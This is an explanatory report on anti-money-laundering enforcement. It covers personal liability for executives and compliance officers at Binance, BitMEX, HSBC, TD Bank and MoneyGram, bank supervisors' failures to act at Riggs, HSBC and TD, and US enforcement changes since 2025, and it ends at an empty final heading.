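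### What prosecutors must prove

The BSA requires the firm to run an AML programme, but an individual can commit a crime by wilfully violating the act or causing the firm to violate it. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison, or ten if the violation is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. Prosecutors have to show that the firm broke the law and that the person helped cause the violation, knowing the conduct was unlawful.

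Companies are easier to convict than individuals, partly because some courts will add together what a company's different employees knew. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, on the theory that the bank knew whatever its employees collectively knew. Prosecutors can't combine knowledge this way against an individual.

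That difference matters most at a large bank, where no single person may see the whole problem. At TD, the tellers who suspected Da Ying Sze of laundering money had no say over the monitoring software, and the executives who held the budget flat may never have heard of him. An executive on trial could also point out that a committee had approved each decision. Federal food and drug law partly avoids this difficulty by letting prosecutors convict a responsible executive of a misdemeanour without proving that he knew about the violation, but the BSA has no equivalent offence.

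A civil case is easier to win than a criminal one because recklessness is enough. The law allows FinCEN to penalise a "partner, director, officer, or employee" of a financial firm, but FinCEN cannot send anyone to prison.

### Zhao and the founders of BitMEX

Founders of cryptocurrency exchanges have been easier to prosecute because they made the important decisions themselves, often in writing. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *United States' Sentencing Memorandum* (2024), Zhao personally decided what AML standards Binance would meet, and employees discussed how hard it was to introduce controls because he "doesn't see a need to". Prosecutors also had recordings of calls in which he and other managers planned how to keep their American VIP customers.

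Zhao's plea agreement recommended a $50 million fine but left the prison term to the judge. The federal sentencing guidelines, which are advisory, suggested 12 to 18 months if Zhao had known or believed that some of the money passing through Binance was criminal, and 10 to 16 months otherwise. Prosecutors asked for 36 months. They argued that the guidelines for BSA offences were written with small businesses in mind. The recommended sentence rises only once, when the sum involved passes $100,000, so the range is the same for just over $100,000 as for $1 trillion. For fraud, by contrast, the guidelines keep adding to the sentence until losses pass $550 million.

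Zhao's lawyers asked for five months of probation in Abu Dhabi, Banking Dive reported. ABC15's *Binance founder Changpeng Zhao sentenced to 4 months for allowing money laundering* reports that they told the court nobody had ever gone to prison for similar violations. The probation office recommended five months in custody, partly because Zhao had accepted responsibility and resigned. Prosecutors replied that he had come to the United States because the alternative was "a life of flight", and that losing his job was a foreseeable result of his crime. On 30 April 2024 Judge Richard Jones sentenced him to four months in prison.

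The only close precedents were the sentences in the BitMEX case two years earlier. Arthur Hayes, the exchange's former chief executive, received home detention, according to the Justice Department's *Founder And CEO Of Off-Shore Cryptocurrency Derivatives Platform Sentenced*. The Wall Street Journal's *BitMEX Co-Founder Sentenced to Probation on U.S. Compliance Charge* (2022), the law firm Willkie (2022) and the cryptocurrency news site Blockworks reported the other sentences.

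| Person | Role | Sentence | Financial penalty |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Changpeng Zhao | Founder of Binance | Four months in prison | $50 million, plus $150 million to the CFTC |
| Arthur Hayes | Co-founder of BitMEX | Six months' home detention, two years' probation | $10 million |
| Benjamin Delo | Co-founder of BitMEX | 30 months' probation | $10 million |
| Samuel Reed | Co-founder of BitMEX | 18 months' probation | $10 million |
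| Gregory Dwyer | Head of business development at BitMEX | One year's probation | $150,000 |

Prosecutors tried to distinguish Zhao's case from Hayes's by comparing how many suspicious transactions each man's exchange had failed to report. By that measure, they wrote, Zhao's violations were about 170 times more severe. The comparison is crude because it depends on how many transactions investigators looked for, but nobody seriously disputed that Binance was the larger case.

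Zhao's two financial penalties were also light, totaling $200 million, or no more than 2% of his estimated wealth. On the day he was sentenced, Fortune (2024) described him as "utterly victorious" over his old rival Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the exchange FTX, who had just received 25 years in prison for stealing customers' money. President Trump pardoned Zhao and all four BitMEX executives in 2025.

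### Senior executives at HSBC and TD

HSBC's 2012 agreement left prosecutors free to charge individuals, but they never did. David Bagley, the group's head of compliance, announced at a Senate hearing in July 2012 that he was stepping down. Stephen Green, who had been chief executive and then chairman for most of the period the case covered, was by then a British trade minister.

Prosecutors did not explain why they charged no one at HSBC. One likely obstacle was time, because most federal charges must be brought within five years and HSBC's staff had stopped altering payment messages in 2006. HSBC could waive that deadline for itself in its agreement, but its executives had no reason to do the same. Another likely obstacle was mixed evidence of intent. The group's head of compliance had ordered an end to the altered messages but had also granted the extensions that let them continue, and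 a defence lawyer could have relied heavily on the order.

The inquiry at TD may not be over. The bank's plea agreement requires it to keep cooperating in investigations of individuals, according to American Banker's *Ex-TD employee pleads guilty to helping move $26M to Colombia*. The TD employees whom prosecutors have publicly charged all worked in or around its branches.

FinCEN has penalised a senior executive of a large bank at least once. In 2020 it imposed a $450,000 civil penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the former chief operational risk officer of U.S. Bank. The bank had capped the number of alerts its monitoring software could produce so that its small staff could keep up, and LaFontaine had left the cap in place despite warnings from subordinates. TD's conduct was similar in some ways, which suggests that FinCEN could at least attempt a civil case against an individual there, though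 it has announced none.

### Compliance officers

The leading case on compliance officers concerns Thomas Haider, who ran compliance at MoneyGram until May 2008. The Justice Department's *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit* lists the facts he eventually admitted. In 2006 and 2007, MoneyGram's fraud department proposed a policy for dropping outlets with a high risk of fraud. The sales department objected, and the company did not adopt one while Haider was there.

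In April 2007 MoneyGram's fraud department sent Haider and other managers spreadsheets on 49 Canadian outlets that had accounted for about 58% of all reported fraud in the company's transfers to Canada over six months. One man, James Ugoh, owned or ran four of them, which had drawn 150 complaints and cost customers more than $300,000. Haider had final authority to close outlets but left the vast majority of the 49 open. He had also organised the AML programme so that the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports generally did not receive the fraud department's figures.

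FinCEN assessed a $1 million penalty against Haider in December 2014 and sued to collect it and to bar him from the financial industry. He argued that the BSA requires companies, not people, to maintain an AML programme. Judge David Doty rejected this argument in January 2016 because the act's penalty provision covers officers and employees and does not exempt the programme requirement. The penalty could therefore apply to someone "responsible for designing and overseeing" the programme, according to the ruling as quoted by Orrick. Crowell & Moring's *Former Chief Compliance Officer Can Be Held Personally Liable for AML Violations* (2016) reads the decision as covering an officer who fails to prevent his firm's wilful violations.

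The law firm WilmerHale (2016) questioned Doty's reasoning because it arguably used a clause about penalties to expand the duties themselves. Doty also ruled that FinCEN would have to prove its allegations at a full trial, without any deference to its own findings on liability. Haider settled before trial in May 2017, paying $250,000 and agreeing not to do compliance work at any money transmitter for three years. Doty's ruling remains a single district court's decision on a preliminary motion, and other courts are free to disagree.

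George Martin, who managed anti-money-laundering investigations at Rabobank's Californian subsidiary, accepted a deferred prosecution agreement and agreed to cooperate. He admitted helping the bank fail to maintain a proper AML programme, partly through a list of "verified" customers whose transactions staff did not have to investigate further. The subsidiary, whose branches near the Mexican border had taken in large amounts of suspicious cash, later pleaded guilty, in February 2018, to conspiring to obstruct an OCC examination.

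The OCC also brought civil charges against Laura Akahoshi, the bank's former chief compliance officer, alleging she helped withhold a consultant's critical report from examiners. It sought an industry ban and a $50,000 penalty. She contested the charges. The bank's former general counsel, Daniel Weiss, accepted a ban and a $50,000 penalty.

Samuel Lim, Binance's compliance chief, paid the CFTC $1.5 million for helping Binance break the law. He is a less sympathetic example than Haider because he took part in the evasion, while Haider had mainly failed to stop misconduct.

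Authorities have also pursued compliance officers at much smaller firms. In January 2017 the SEC brought proceedings against a New York brokerage and its AML officer for allegedly failing to report dozens of suspicious stock sales worth over $24.8 million, according to Money Laundering News' *Settlement of FinCEN Action Against Former AML Chief Compliance Officer* (2017). The SEC alleged that the officer was personally responsible for monitoring customers' transactions, so blame was much easier to assign than it would be at HSBC.

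### Employees who took bribes

The longest sentences went to branch employees at TD. Wilfredo Aquino, an assistant branch manager in Manhattan, processed official cheques for Sze's network and left Sze's name off the bank's currency reports. A colleague had warned him that the activity "looks like money laundering", according to the Justice Department's *Two TD Bank Insiders Sentenced for Facilitating Money Laundering, Fraud*. The others worked on schemes to withdraw money from cash machines in Colombia or opened accounts fraudulently. The Justice Department's *TD Bank Insider Sentenced to Prison for Accepting Bribes* covers Leonardo Ayala's case, and *Former TD Bank worker pleads guilty to $4.8M money laundering* (Once, 2026) covers Gerardo Aquino's.

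| Employee | Conduct | Bribes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilfredo Aquino | About 1,680 official cheques worth over $92 million | Over $11,000 in gift cards | 46 months in prison, July 2026 |
| Leonardo Ayala | Over 150 debit cards, used to withdraw about $5.5 million | Over $6,000 | 24 months in prison, June 2026 |
| Jhonnatan Steven Rodriguez | About 140 accounts opened fraudulently | Amount not given | One year in prison, November 2025 |
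| Oscar Nunez-Flores | Dozens of shell company accounts, used to move over $26 million | About $500 to $2,500 an account | Guilty plea, January 2026 |
| Gerardo Aquino | 86 accounts at one Miami address; about $4.8 million sent to Colombia in all | Over $8,000 | Guilty plea, October 2026; sentencing due in March 2027 |

A sixth employee, Edward Low, received 24 months in July 2026, but mainly for helping thieves take over customers' accounts.

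Ayala received only about a tenth of a cent in bribes for every dollar he helped to move. Prosecutors had little trouble proving intent, because a person who takes cash to unblock a suspicious debit card cannot easily attribute the decision to a committee.

Wilfredo Aquino's sentence was more than eleven times as long as Zhao's, although Zhao's decisions affected far more money. This is partly because they pleaded guilty to different crimes. Aquino pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, which carries up to 20 years, and the sentencing guidelines for laundering rise with the amount laundered. Zhao pleaded guilty only to failing to maintain controls. The law therefore punishes an employee who helps one launderer more severely than an executive whose lack of controls gives thousands of launderers access.

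### Bans and lost bonuses

Authorities can also take away a person's job or pay, which requires less proof than a prison sentence. Zhao's three-year ban from running Binance is one example. Haider's ban was much narrower than the one FinCEN had sought, and it began nine years after he left MoneyGram.

Before its 2012 settlement, HSBC took back bonuses from some of its most senior American AML and compliance officers, Breuer told reporters. Those officers had run a weak programme, but senior executives had frozen their unit's staffing. Some of those executives probably lost their jobs in the turnover of HSBC's top management.

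TD cut 41 executives' pay for 2024 by a total of about C$30 million. Its chief executive, Bharat Masrani, lost most of his pay for the year and retired early. The Justice Department encourages firms to recover bonuses by subtracting the recovered money from their fines, but this barely lowered TD's fine.

### Does personal liability reach the right people?

Supporters of personal liability argue that a manager who expects shareholders to pay any fine has little reason to turn down profitable business. "Corporations only act through the individuals who run them," Garland said when he announced Zhao's plea. Liability might also strengthen a compliance officer's position in arguments with colleagues. If Haider had expected to pay $250,000 of his own money, he might have overruled the sales department.

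Compliance officers reply that they often have responsibility without power. They don't set their own budgets, and the executives who do are harder to prosecute. TD's chief AML officer, for example, had complained of underspending to little effect. Fear of personal liability may also lead an officer to report every unusual payment, which makes useful reports harder to find, or to leave for a safer job. The evidence that liability drives good candidates away comes largely from surveys in which compliance officers say they are worried, and worried officers don't necessarily resign.

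In the Haider case, FinCEN said that it acts only against outlying, egregious conduct, and that this protects the reputation of everyone else in the profession. Haider is a reasonable test of that claim. He had clear warnings and the authority to act on them, so the case against him does not depend on hindsight. It is harder to justify penalising an officer who asked for more staff and didn't get them. It is then fairer to penalise the person who refused the request, if they can be identified from the records.

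### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Britain has tried to create those records in advance. Since March 2016 its Senior Managers Regime has required banks to give regulators a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities, and one named manager must answer for the bank's defences against financial crime. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that area if they show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

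In December 2015, New York's financial regulator proposed requiring a senior officer at each bank to certify every year that the bank's monitoring met the state's standards, with possible criminal penalties for a false or incorrect certificate. The final rule allowed the board to certify instead and left out the explicit criminal penalty.

Britain's regime has produced few penalties, and the best-known ones did not concern money laundering. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 over a failed computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts.

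Regulators penalised two managers of Sonali Bank's British arm for AML failures under the rules that preceded the new regime. In 2016 they fined its money-laundering reporting officer £17,900 and banned him from compliance posts, and in 2018 they fined its former chief executive £76,400. Those rules therefore already allowed regulators to punish a chief executive for weak AML controls, at least at a small bank where the lines of responsibility were short.

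A low number of cases could mean that managers have become more careful, or that responsibility at a large bank remains hard to prove even when the responsible managers are named in writing. In a 2020 review by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, a large majority of firms said the regime had improved behaviour, although firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that.

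## Supervisors who saw the failures and did not act

Bank examiners often learn about weak controls long before prosecutors do. The OCC's examiners privately criticised the AML programmes of Riggs Bank and HSBC's American bank for years before the agency issued a public order against either. Senate investigators later obtained many of the examination records, so outsiders can see where those two cases stalled, but much less is public about TD Bank.

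### How an examination becomes an order

Federal law requires banking agencies to review a bank's AML procedures in each examination. At the largest national banks, OCC examiners work year-round, reviewing one business after another. Smaller banks usually get a full examination every 12 to 18 months.

Examiners read the bank's risk assessment and then test its controls. They might pull a sample of customer files, check how analysts handled alerts, and look for transactions the bank should have reported. They discuss their conclusions with managers and then write to the bank. The OCC calls a weakness that managers must fix a "matter requiring attention". The bank responds with a plan and a deadline, and examiners are supposed to return and check that the fix works.

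If it doesn't, the examiners can recommend a public order, but lawyers and senior officials in Washington usually have to agree. By law, an agency must issue a cease-and-desist order when a bank has failed to maintain the required AML procedures or to correct a problem with them that the agency had already reported to it. In practice, the agency decides what counts as such a problem. Under 2007 guidance, it would ordinarily be a substantial deficiency in a required part of the programme, so officials who want to avoid an order can treat a weakness as less serious than that.

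### Riggs Bank

Riggs was a Washington bank that held accounts for embassies and foreign leaders, including Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator. In *Money Laundering and Foreign Corruption* (2004), the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Riggs had neglected its anti-money-laundering duties since at least 1997 "despite frequent warnings from OCC regulators".

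Civic Research Institute's *Money Laundering, Terrorism and Financial Institutions* summarises several reasons why the warnings did not lead to action. The OCC kept accepting Riggs's promises to fix its controls, and put off enforcement each time. It ignored an examiner who urged it to look more closely. Several of its examination reports to Riggs's board barely discussed the AML problems, so directors who relied on them could have missed how serious the problems were. The agency began penalty proceedings only after journalists wrote about political figures' accounts at the bank.

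Riggs paid a $25 million fine in 2004 (Senate Banking Committee hearing, *Bank Secrecy Act Enforcement*, 2004). The head of the OCC, John D. Hawke, told senators that "there was a failure of supervision" (OCC, *Comptroller Hawke Directs Review of Agency's Handling Of Bank Secrecy Act Compliance*, 2004). He said the agency should have insisted on fixes much earlier, and gave an internal team 90 days to review what had happened.

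More seriously, the staff report alleged that an OCC examiner had kept details of the Pinochet relationship out of the agency's files about a month before he accepted a job at Riggs. Two other examiners said he had told them to leave the material out, but he disputed this in testimony. The OCC referred the matter to federal prosecutors, according to a report carried by Probe International (2004). The OCC had also let a former examiner who worked for Riggs attend its AML meetings with the bank. In December 2004 Congress barred senior examiners from working for a bank they had overseen until a year after they left the government.

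### HSBC's 83 findings

In July 2012, five months before HSBC's settlement, the same subcommittee published a report on HSBC that described another case in which the OCC had inherited a troubled bank. HSBC's American bank had a New York charter when the Federal Reserve and the state made it sign the 2003 agreement on AML repairs. When the bank switched to a national charter in July 2004, the OCC took over the agreement, and it ended the agreement in 2006. Lowe (2012), in *HSBC Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, used facts HSBC admitted to show that by 2007 the bank had fewer AML employees than its internal plans required.

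OCC examiners kept finding problems at the bank, and the subcommittee counted 83 AML matters requiring attention in the roughly five years before the October 2010 order. In 2007 an examiner who had looked at the bank's embassy accounts recommended a cease-and-desist order, but his superiors decided against one. The agency took no AML enforcement action between the end of the old agreement and the 2010 order.

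How the OCC classified the findings helps explain this. The agency treated a pattern of AML weaknesses as a consumer compliance matter, like the accuracy of loan disclosures. Other federal bank regulators considered AML when judging a bank's safety and management. A bad management rating worries directors and can block a merger, so HSBC's managers had less to fear under the OCC's approach.

The OCC also avoided citing a bank for violating a single required part of an AML programme, such as independent testing or staff training. Examiners recorded such a failure as a matter requiring attention, and the agency cited a violation only if it judged that the programme as a whole had failed. But examiners usually looked at one HSBC business at a time, so they could find weak monitoring in one department and poor customer files in another without anyone having to decide whether the whole programme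 had failed. A programme violation would have required a public order, but the OCC could keep adding individual findings without having to act.

The 83 findings show that the OCC noticed the problems, but the number doesn't measure how severe they were. Some findings were surely minor, and examiners could have split one large problem into several findings or combined several problems into one.

Outside pressure led the OCC to widen its examination of HSBC in 2009, after law enforcement agencies told it about their own inquiries into money passing through the bank. In September 2010 the OCC sent HSBC a long letter that described, among other things, about 17,000 unreviewed alerts. The public order followed within weeks.

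Thomas Curry, who headed the OCC by 2012, told the subcommittee that the agency should have acted sooner. The OCC (2012) promised in its testimony to give examiners more room to cite violations of individual programme requirements, and to look for ways to assess a bank's overall AML compliance more quickly. It also promised that its specialist review team would respond faster when a bank accumulated findings. These changes addressed the weaknesses the subcommittee had identified, and by promising them the OCC in effect admitted that its old system had been part of the problem.

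Wachovia, a large bank that Wells Fargo bought at the end of 2008, may be a similar case, but there is less evidence. In March 2010 it admitted that it had failed to monitor payments from Mexican currency exchange houses properly between 2004 and 2007. The OCC issued its own order and a $50 million penalty at the same time as the criminal settlement, about three years after that period. This was slow, but the settlement documents contain little about what examiners had noticed or told the bank before then, so the delay could reflect a long investigation rather than a decision to tolerate the problem.

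### TD Bank's missing examination record

TD had plenty of warnings. The table combines public events with warnings that appear in the facts TD admitted in 2024.

| Date | Event | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | The OCC and FinCEN penalise TD $37.5 million for failing to report suspicious activity linked to a Ponzi scheme | Yes |
| 2019 | A consultant finds that outdated settings in the monitoring software produce too many poor alerts | No |
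| 2021 | Another consultant finds that the technology makes it hard to add new monitoring rules | No |
| February 2022 | TD agrees to buy First Horizon, a bank in Tennessee, for $13.4 billion | Yes |
| May 2023 | TD and First Horizon abandon the deal because TD cannot say when regulators will approve it | Yes |
| August 2023 | TD discloses inquiries by regulators and the Justice Department into its AML programme | Yes |
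| October 2024 | The OCC, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve issue orders, and TD pleads guilty | Yes |

The first and last rows of the table are eleven years apart. The private warnings in it come from people TD hired, and TD's internal auditors raised concerns too. Nobody has published the OCC's own findings from those years. OCC examiners may have missed that TD did not monitor most of its payments, although checking which payments the software covers is a basic test. Or they may have found the gap and relied on warning the bank privately, as they did at HSBC. The two failures would need different remedies, and outsiders cannot tell which one happened.

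The failed merger shows that supervisors had some influence before the orders. The press reported that regulators' concerns about TD's AML controls had held up their approval, and TD paid First Horizon $225 million when the deal ended. A regulator can impose a large cost on a growing bank by withholding its consent. But it does not have to explain its reasons publicly, so depositors and investors learned little about TD's problems.

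Neither the OCC nor the Treasury inspector general who audits it appears to have published a review of how the OCC supervised TD. An inspector general must investigate when a bank failure causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund, but no similar rule applies when a bank survives after letting criminals launder money for years. A detailed public account of how HSBC was supervised exists because a Senate subcommittee with the power to demand documents chose to investigate.

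### United Texas Bank changes supervisors

United Texas Bank, a Dallas bank with about $1 billion in assets, serves foreign banks and cryptocurrency companies. In May 2023 examiners found weaknesses in how the bank oversaw both groups. The Federal Reserve and the Texas Department of Banking issued a joint cease-and-desist order in August 2024, 15 months later. The bank was still under that order when it applied in November 2025 to become a national bank, which would make the OCC its main supervisor.

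Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, generally forbids such a move. Congress wanted to stop "charter shopping", in which a troubled bank looks for a more lenient supervisor. HSBC converted its charter in 2004, before this law passed.

The law allows an exception if the new regulator sends the existing ones a plan for dealing with the bank's problems, they do not object within 30 days, and the new regulator then carries out the plan. In its *Corporate Decision #1375* (2026), the OCC recorded that neither the Federal Reserve nor Texas objected. The OCC approved the conversion on 15 May on condition that the bank accept a new order with "substantively similar" terms.

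Michael Barr, the only Federal Reserve governor to dissent, argued in *Statement on Conversion of United Texas Bank by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026) that regulators should rarely grant an exception without compelling reasons, and that this bank had offered none. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the OCC in August to revoke the charter. Her letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) cites a 2012 statement in which the regulators said they would generally make exceptions only for banks that had already substantially dealt with their problems or undergone a major change, such as new owners.

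Warren's objection is stronger as a criticism of policy than as a claim that the OCC broke the law. The agencies seem to have followed the steps in the exception, and the 2012 statement described only what would "generally" happen. But the agencies have not published evidence that the bank had made enough progress to meet their standard.

The two orders' terms are also in dispute. Warren wrote that the OCC's order seemed to drop separate requirements on corporate governance, including the qualifications of board members. American Banker's *Warren presses OCC to revoke United Texas Bank charter* (2026) reported that the OCC's order carried over requirements on board oversight. Both could be right, because an order can make directors oversee AML work without setting rules on who may serve. The OCC added detail in one respect by requiring the bank, before converting, to introduce standard agreements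 that made its foreign bank customers disclose any other banks using their accounts, with limits on how many could do so.

On 4 September the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that it had ended its order against United Texas Bank. Campbell (2026), in *Fed ends enforcement action against United Texas Bank*, noted the criticism of the conversion. The most likely reason for ending the order is administrative, since the OCC had become the main supervisor and its new order was already in force. The termination is therefore poor evidence either that the bank fixed its controls or that it escaped supervision. How strictly the OCC enforces its own order will be a better test, but outsiders may not be able to judge that for years.

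### Why supervisors hold back

Deference to managers is probably the main reason supervisors did not act at Riggs and HSBC. Examiners depend on a bank's staff for information and work with them for years, and a manager with a plausible repair plan can always ask for more time. Issuing an order also starts a fight with the bank's lawyers, which examiners can avoid by issuing another private finding. This deference extends beyond money laundering cases. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its staff had not made the bank fix problems quickly enough.

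Confidentiality makes that deference easier, though it does not by itself stop a regulator from issuing an order. Shareholders cannot press managers to fix a problem they do not know about, and reporters cannot ask why a regulator tolerated it. At Riggs, the OCC moved towards a penalty once the press had the story.

Thin staffing is a less convincing explanation in the HSBC case. The OCC had enough people to write 83 findings, and the problem was what it decided to do with them. Staffing may matter more in follow-up work, because checking that a new monitoring system works takes longer than reading a bank's promise to install one.

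Divided authority also played a part. FinCEN depends on the banking agencies to tell it what their examiners find. After the Riggs case, the agencies agreed to report significant violations, but this works only if they classify a problem as significant. At HSBC, the OCC could examine the American bank but not HSBC Mexico, where much of the dirty money entered. A bank may also be able to change its regulator. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues studied state-chartered banks that federal and state examiners took turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered the same banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. The ratings concerned financial soundness, not AML, and the result does not show that the OCC is more lenient than the Federal Reserve, but it supports the worry that a bank can gain by choosing its supervisor.

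The movement of staff between regulators and banks attracts more suspicion than the evidence supports. The allegations at Riggs were alarming, but they concerned one examiner. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more regulators left for banks when enforcement was intense. If examiners commonly went easy on banks to win jobs, banks should hire more of them when enforcement is weak. Banks in trouble apparently want people who understand the rules. This pattern can't rule out favours in individual cases, which would leave little trace in employment data.

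### Problems the public never sees

Regulators reply that outsiders see only supervision's failures. An examiner who notices a broken alert system and gets the bank to fix it within a few months has prevented harm, but the press doesn't report it. They also argue that secrecy encourages managers to speak freely to examiners, and that a public warning could frighten depositors or show criminals which bank to use. If every finding led to an order, banks would have a reason to hide problems and examiners might hesitate to record small ones.

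This is plausible, and probably true of many routine faults. Examiners make far more findings than agencies issue orders, and most banks never become scandals. But a bank could also avoid scandal because nobody detected its weak controls, or because no criminal happened to exploit them. For years, Riggs and HSBC would have looked like successes of private supervision, since both were answering examiners' criticisms and neither was under a public AML order.

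To test the claim, researchers would need to know how often banks fix AML findings on time and how often the same fault returns. The Federal Reserve publishes the total number of outstanding findings, but not each bank's history. Regulators could release findings after, say, ten years, when the software and most of the managers would have changed. They could also publish, without naming banks, how many AML findings had stayed open for more than two years, since launderers could not use that number.

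## US enforcement since 2025: pardons, new charging rules and the Bank of America penalty

Prosecutors settled with HSBC under President Obama and with Binance and TD Bank under President Biden. Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he has pardoned the founders of Binance and BitMEX, and the Justice Department has narrowed the cases it brings against cryptocurrency firms. But in October 2026 his Treasury Department imposed a penalty of more than a billion dollars on Bank of America for neglecting its AML duties.

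### The BitMEX pardons

On 27 March 2025 Trump pardoned four former BitMEX executives and HDR Global Trading, the company behind the exchange. HDR was apparently the first company to receive a presidential pardon. All five had pleaded guilty to BSA offences.

A pardon ends any remaining federal criminal punishment and lifts most of the legal disadvantages of a conviction. It does not declare the person innocent, remove the case from court records, or cover state crimes or civil orders. The Supreme Court held in 1877 that a pardon also does not entitle anyone to a refund of money already in the Treasury.

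The four executives had already finished their sentences, so they gained little beyond a better legal standing. The company, sentenced only ten weeks earlier, gained more. The pardon ended its two-year probation and excused any unpaid part of its $100 million fine, but its 2021 civil settlement remained in force.

### New instructions for prosecutors

On 7 April 2025 Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, sent prosecutors a memo titled *Ending Regulation by Prosecution*. He wrote that the Justice Department "is not a digital assets regulator". He told prosecutors to stop pursuing exchanges and mixing services for what their users did, or for unwitting breaches of regulations, and to close investigations that did not fit the new policy. He also disbanded the National Cryptocurrency Enforcement Team, which the department had set up in 2021.

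The memo still allows prosecutors to charge a firm with a licensing or BSA violation if they have evidence that it knew of the requirement and wilfully broke it. Binance's managers discussed in writing how to keep American customers without appearing to, so prosecutors could probably have brought the Binance case under the new policy. The memo made a bigger difference for unlicensed money transmitting, the crime that KuCoin and OKX admitted, because prosecutors could previously prove it without showing that a firm knew it needed a licence.

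Some cryptocurrency cases continued. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, a developer of the mixing service Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the laundering and sanctions charges. In December Paxful, a platform where users traded tokens directly with each other, agreed to plead guilty. Prosecutors calculated a penalty of $112.5 million but accepted $4 million because the company could not pay more. FinCEN imposed a separate $3.5 million penalty, according to the law firm Sheppard.

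The department changed its general rules for companies on 12 May 2025. Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Criminal Division, promised not to prosecute a company that reports its own wrongdoing, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. Previously, such a company had only a presumption that it would not be prosecuted. A company that narrowly misses these conditions, perhaps because it reported too late, should normally get a non-prosecution agreement shorter than three years, with no monitor and 75% off the lowest fine in the guidelines. Other companies can get at most 50% off. These terms would have helped Binance and TD little, since neither reported itself and each received only a 20% discount for partial cooperation.

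In a second memo that day, Galeotti told prosecutors to require a monitor only when the expected benefit justified the cost. They had to consider whether a regulator already oversaw the company, cap the monitor's hourly rates, approve a budget and review existing monitorships. This test favours banks more than Binance because regulators already examine banks. Even so, by that September prosecutors were discussing ending Binance's monitorship early.

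Galeotti kept money laundering among prosecutors' priorities. Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End Developments in Anti-Money Laundering* quotes his list, which includes "complex money laundering" and threats to the financial system by "gatekeepers", meaning firms such as banks that control access to it. He also named Chinese money-laundering organisations and firms that enable transactions by cartels.

### Company owners and the SEC's lawsuit

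The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021, required most small companies to tell FinCEN who owned them. FinCEN expected about 32 million companies to report. In March 2025 the Treasury said it would not enforce the law against American companies or citizens, and FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. FinCEN made the exemption permanent in a final rule announced on 11 August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report.

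The exemption depends on where a company was formed, so a foreign criminal can avoid reporting by setting up a company in Delaware. Da Ying Sze's associates used shell companies to open accounts at TD. A central register might have helped investigators connect the companies, although criminals can file false information. Banks must still identify the owners of their corporate customers. Sanneh (2026), in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, pointed out that FinCEN was rewriting those duties even as the administration eliminated most reporting to the government. The loss of that reporting makes the banks' own checks more important.

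On 29 May 2025 the SEC dropped its lawsuit against Binance and Zhao. It described this as a policy decision and did not concede that its allegations were wrong. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so the SEC cannot bring the same claims again, even under a future president.

### Zhao's pardon

The White House announced Zhao's pardon on 23 October 2025. Its press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the Biden administration had prosecuted him as part of a "war on cryptocurrency". Zhao had already served his four-month sentence, but the pardon may have lifted his three-year ban from running Binance, which came from the criminal settlement.

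Trump did not pardon Binance itself. The company's conviction and its settlements with the agencies remain in force, as the table shows.

| Recipient | What the pardon ended | What it left in force |
|---|---|---|
| HDR Global Trading (BitMEX) | Probation and any unpaid part of the criminal fine | The 2021 civil settlement |
| Four BitMEX executives | Remaining legal effects of their convictions | Civil orders; fines already paid |
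| Changpeng Zhao | Remaining legal effects of his conviction, possibly including the ban | His CFTC order and $150 million payment; all of Binance's own obligations |

### FinCEN's proposed rules

FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would make it harder for regulators to act against a bank over its AML programme. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) explains that the proposal separates "establishing" a programme, which broadly means designing it properly, from "maintaining" it, which means running it. If a bank designed its programme well but ran it badly, regulators could generally act only on a "significant or systemic" failure.

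This threshold could protect a bank that filed a few dozen reports late, but it would not have protected TD, whose software did not monitor most of its transactions. FinCEN also says it does not intend "regulatory second-guessing" of reasonable decisions about resources. The effect of this policy would depend largely on what regulators accept as reasonable, since TD's executives might have called their flat compliance budget reasonable.

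Banking regulators would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice, and a chance to comment, before they formally identified deficiencies or violations in a bank's programme. This could help with one problem in the HSBC case, where FinCEN depended on the OCC to tell it about the findings the OCC had accumulated. But it would add a step to a slow process and give FinCEN, a Treasury bureau, more influence over the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which Congress designed to be more independent of the president.

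Another proposal, from FinCEN, would strengthen enforcement by formalising rewards for whistleblowers of up to 30% of the penalties collected in cases worth more than $1 million. A case that brought in $450 million, the amount Bank of America owed under FinCEN's order after credits, could earn the whistleblower who prompted it up to $135 million. A firm's compliance staff could qualify after a 120-day waiting period, and the rule would forbid retaliation against them. This would give people in the position of Binance's dismissed investigators a strong reason to go to the government.

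Late in 2026 FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on many more cross-border payments, including cryptocurrency transfers, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. The plan had never taken effect, so withdrawing it did not relax any of firms' existing duties.

### What Bank of America did

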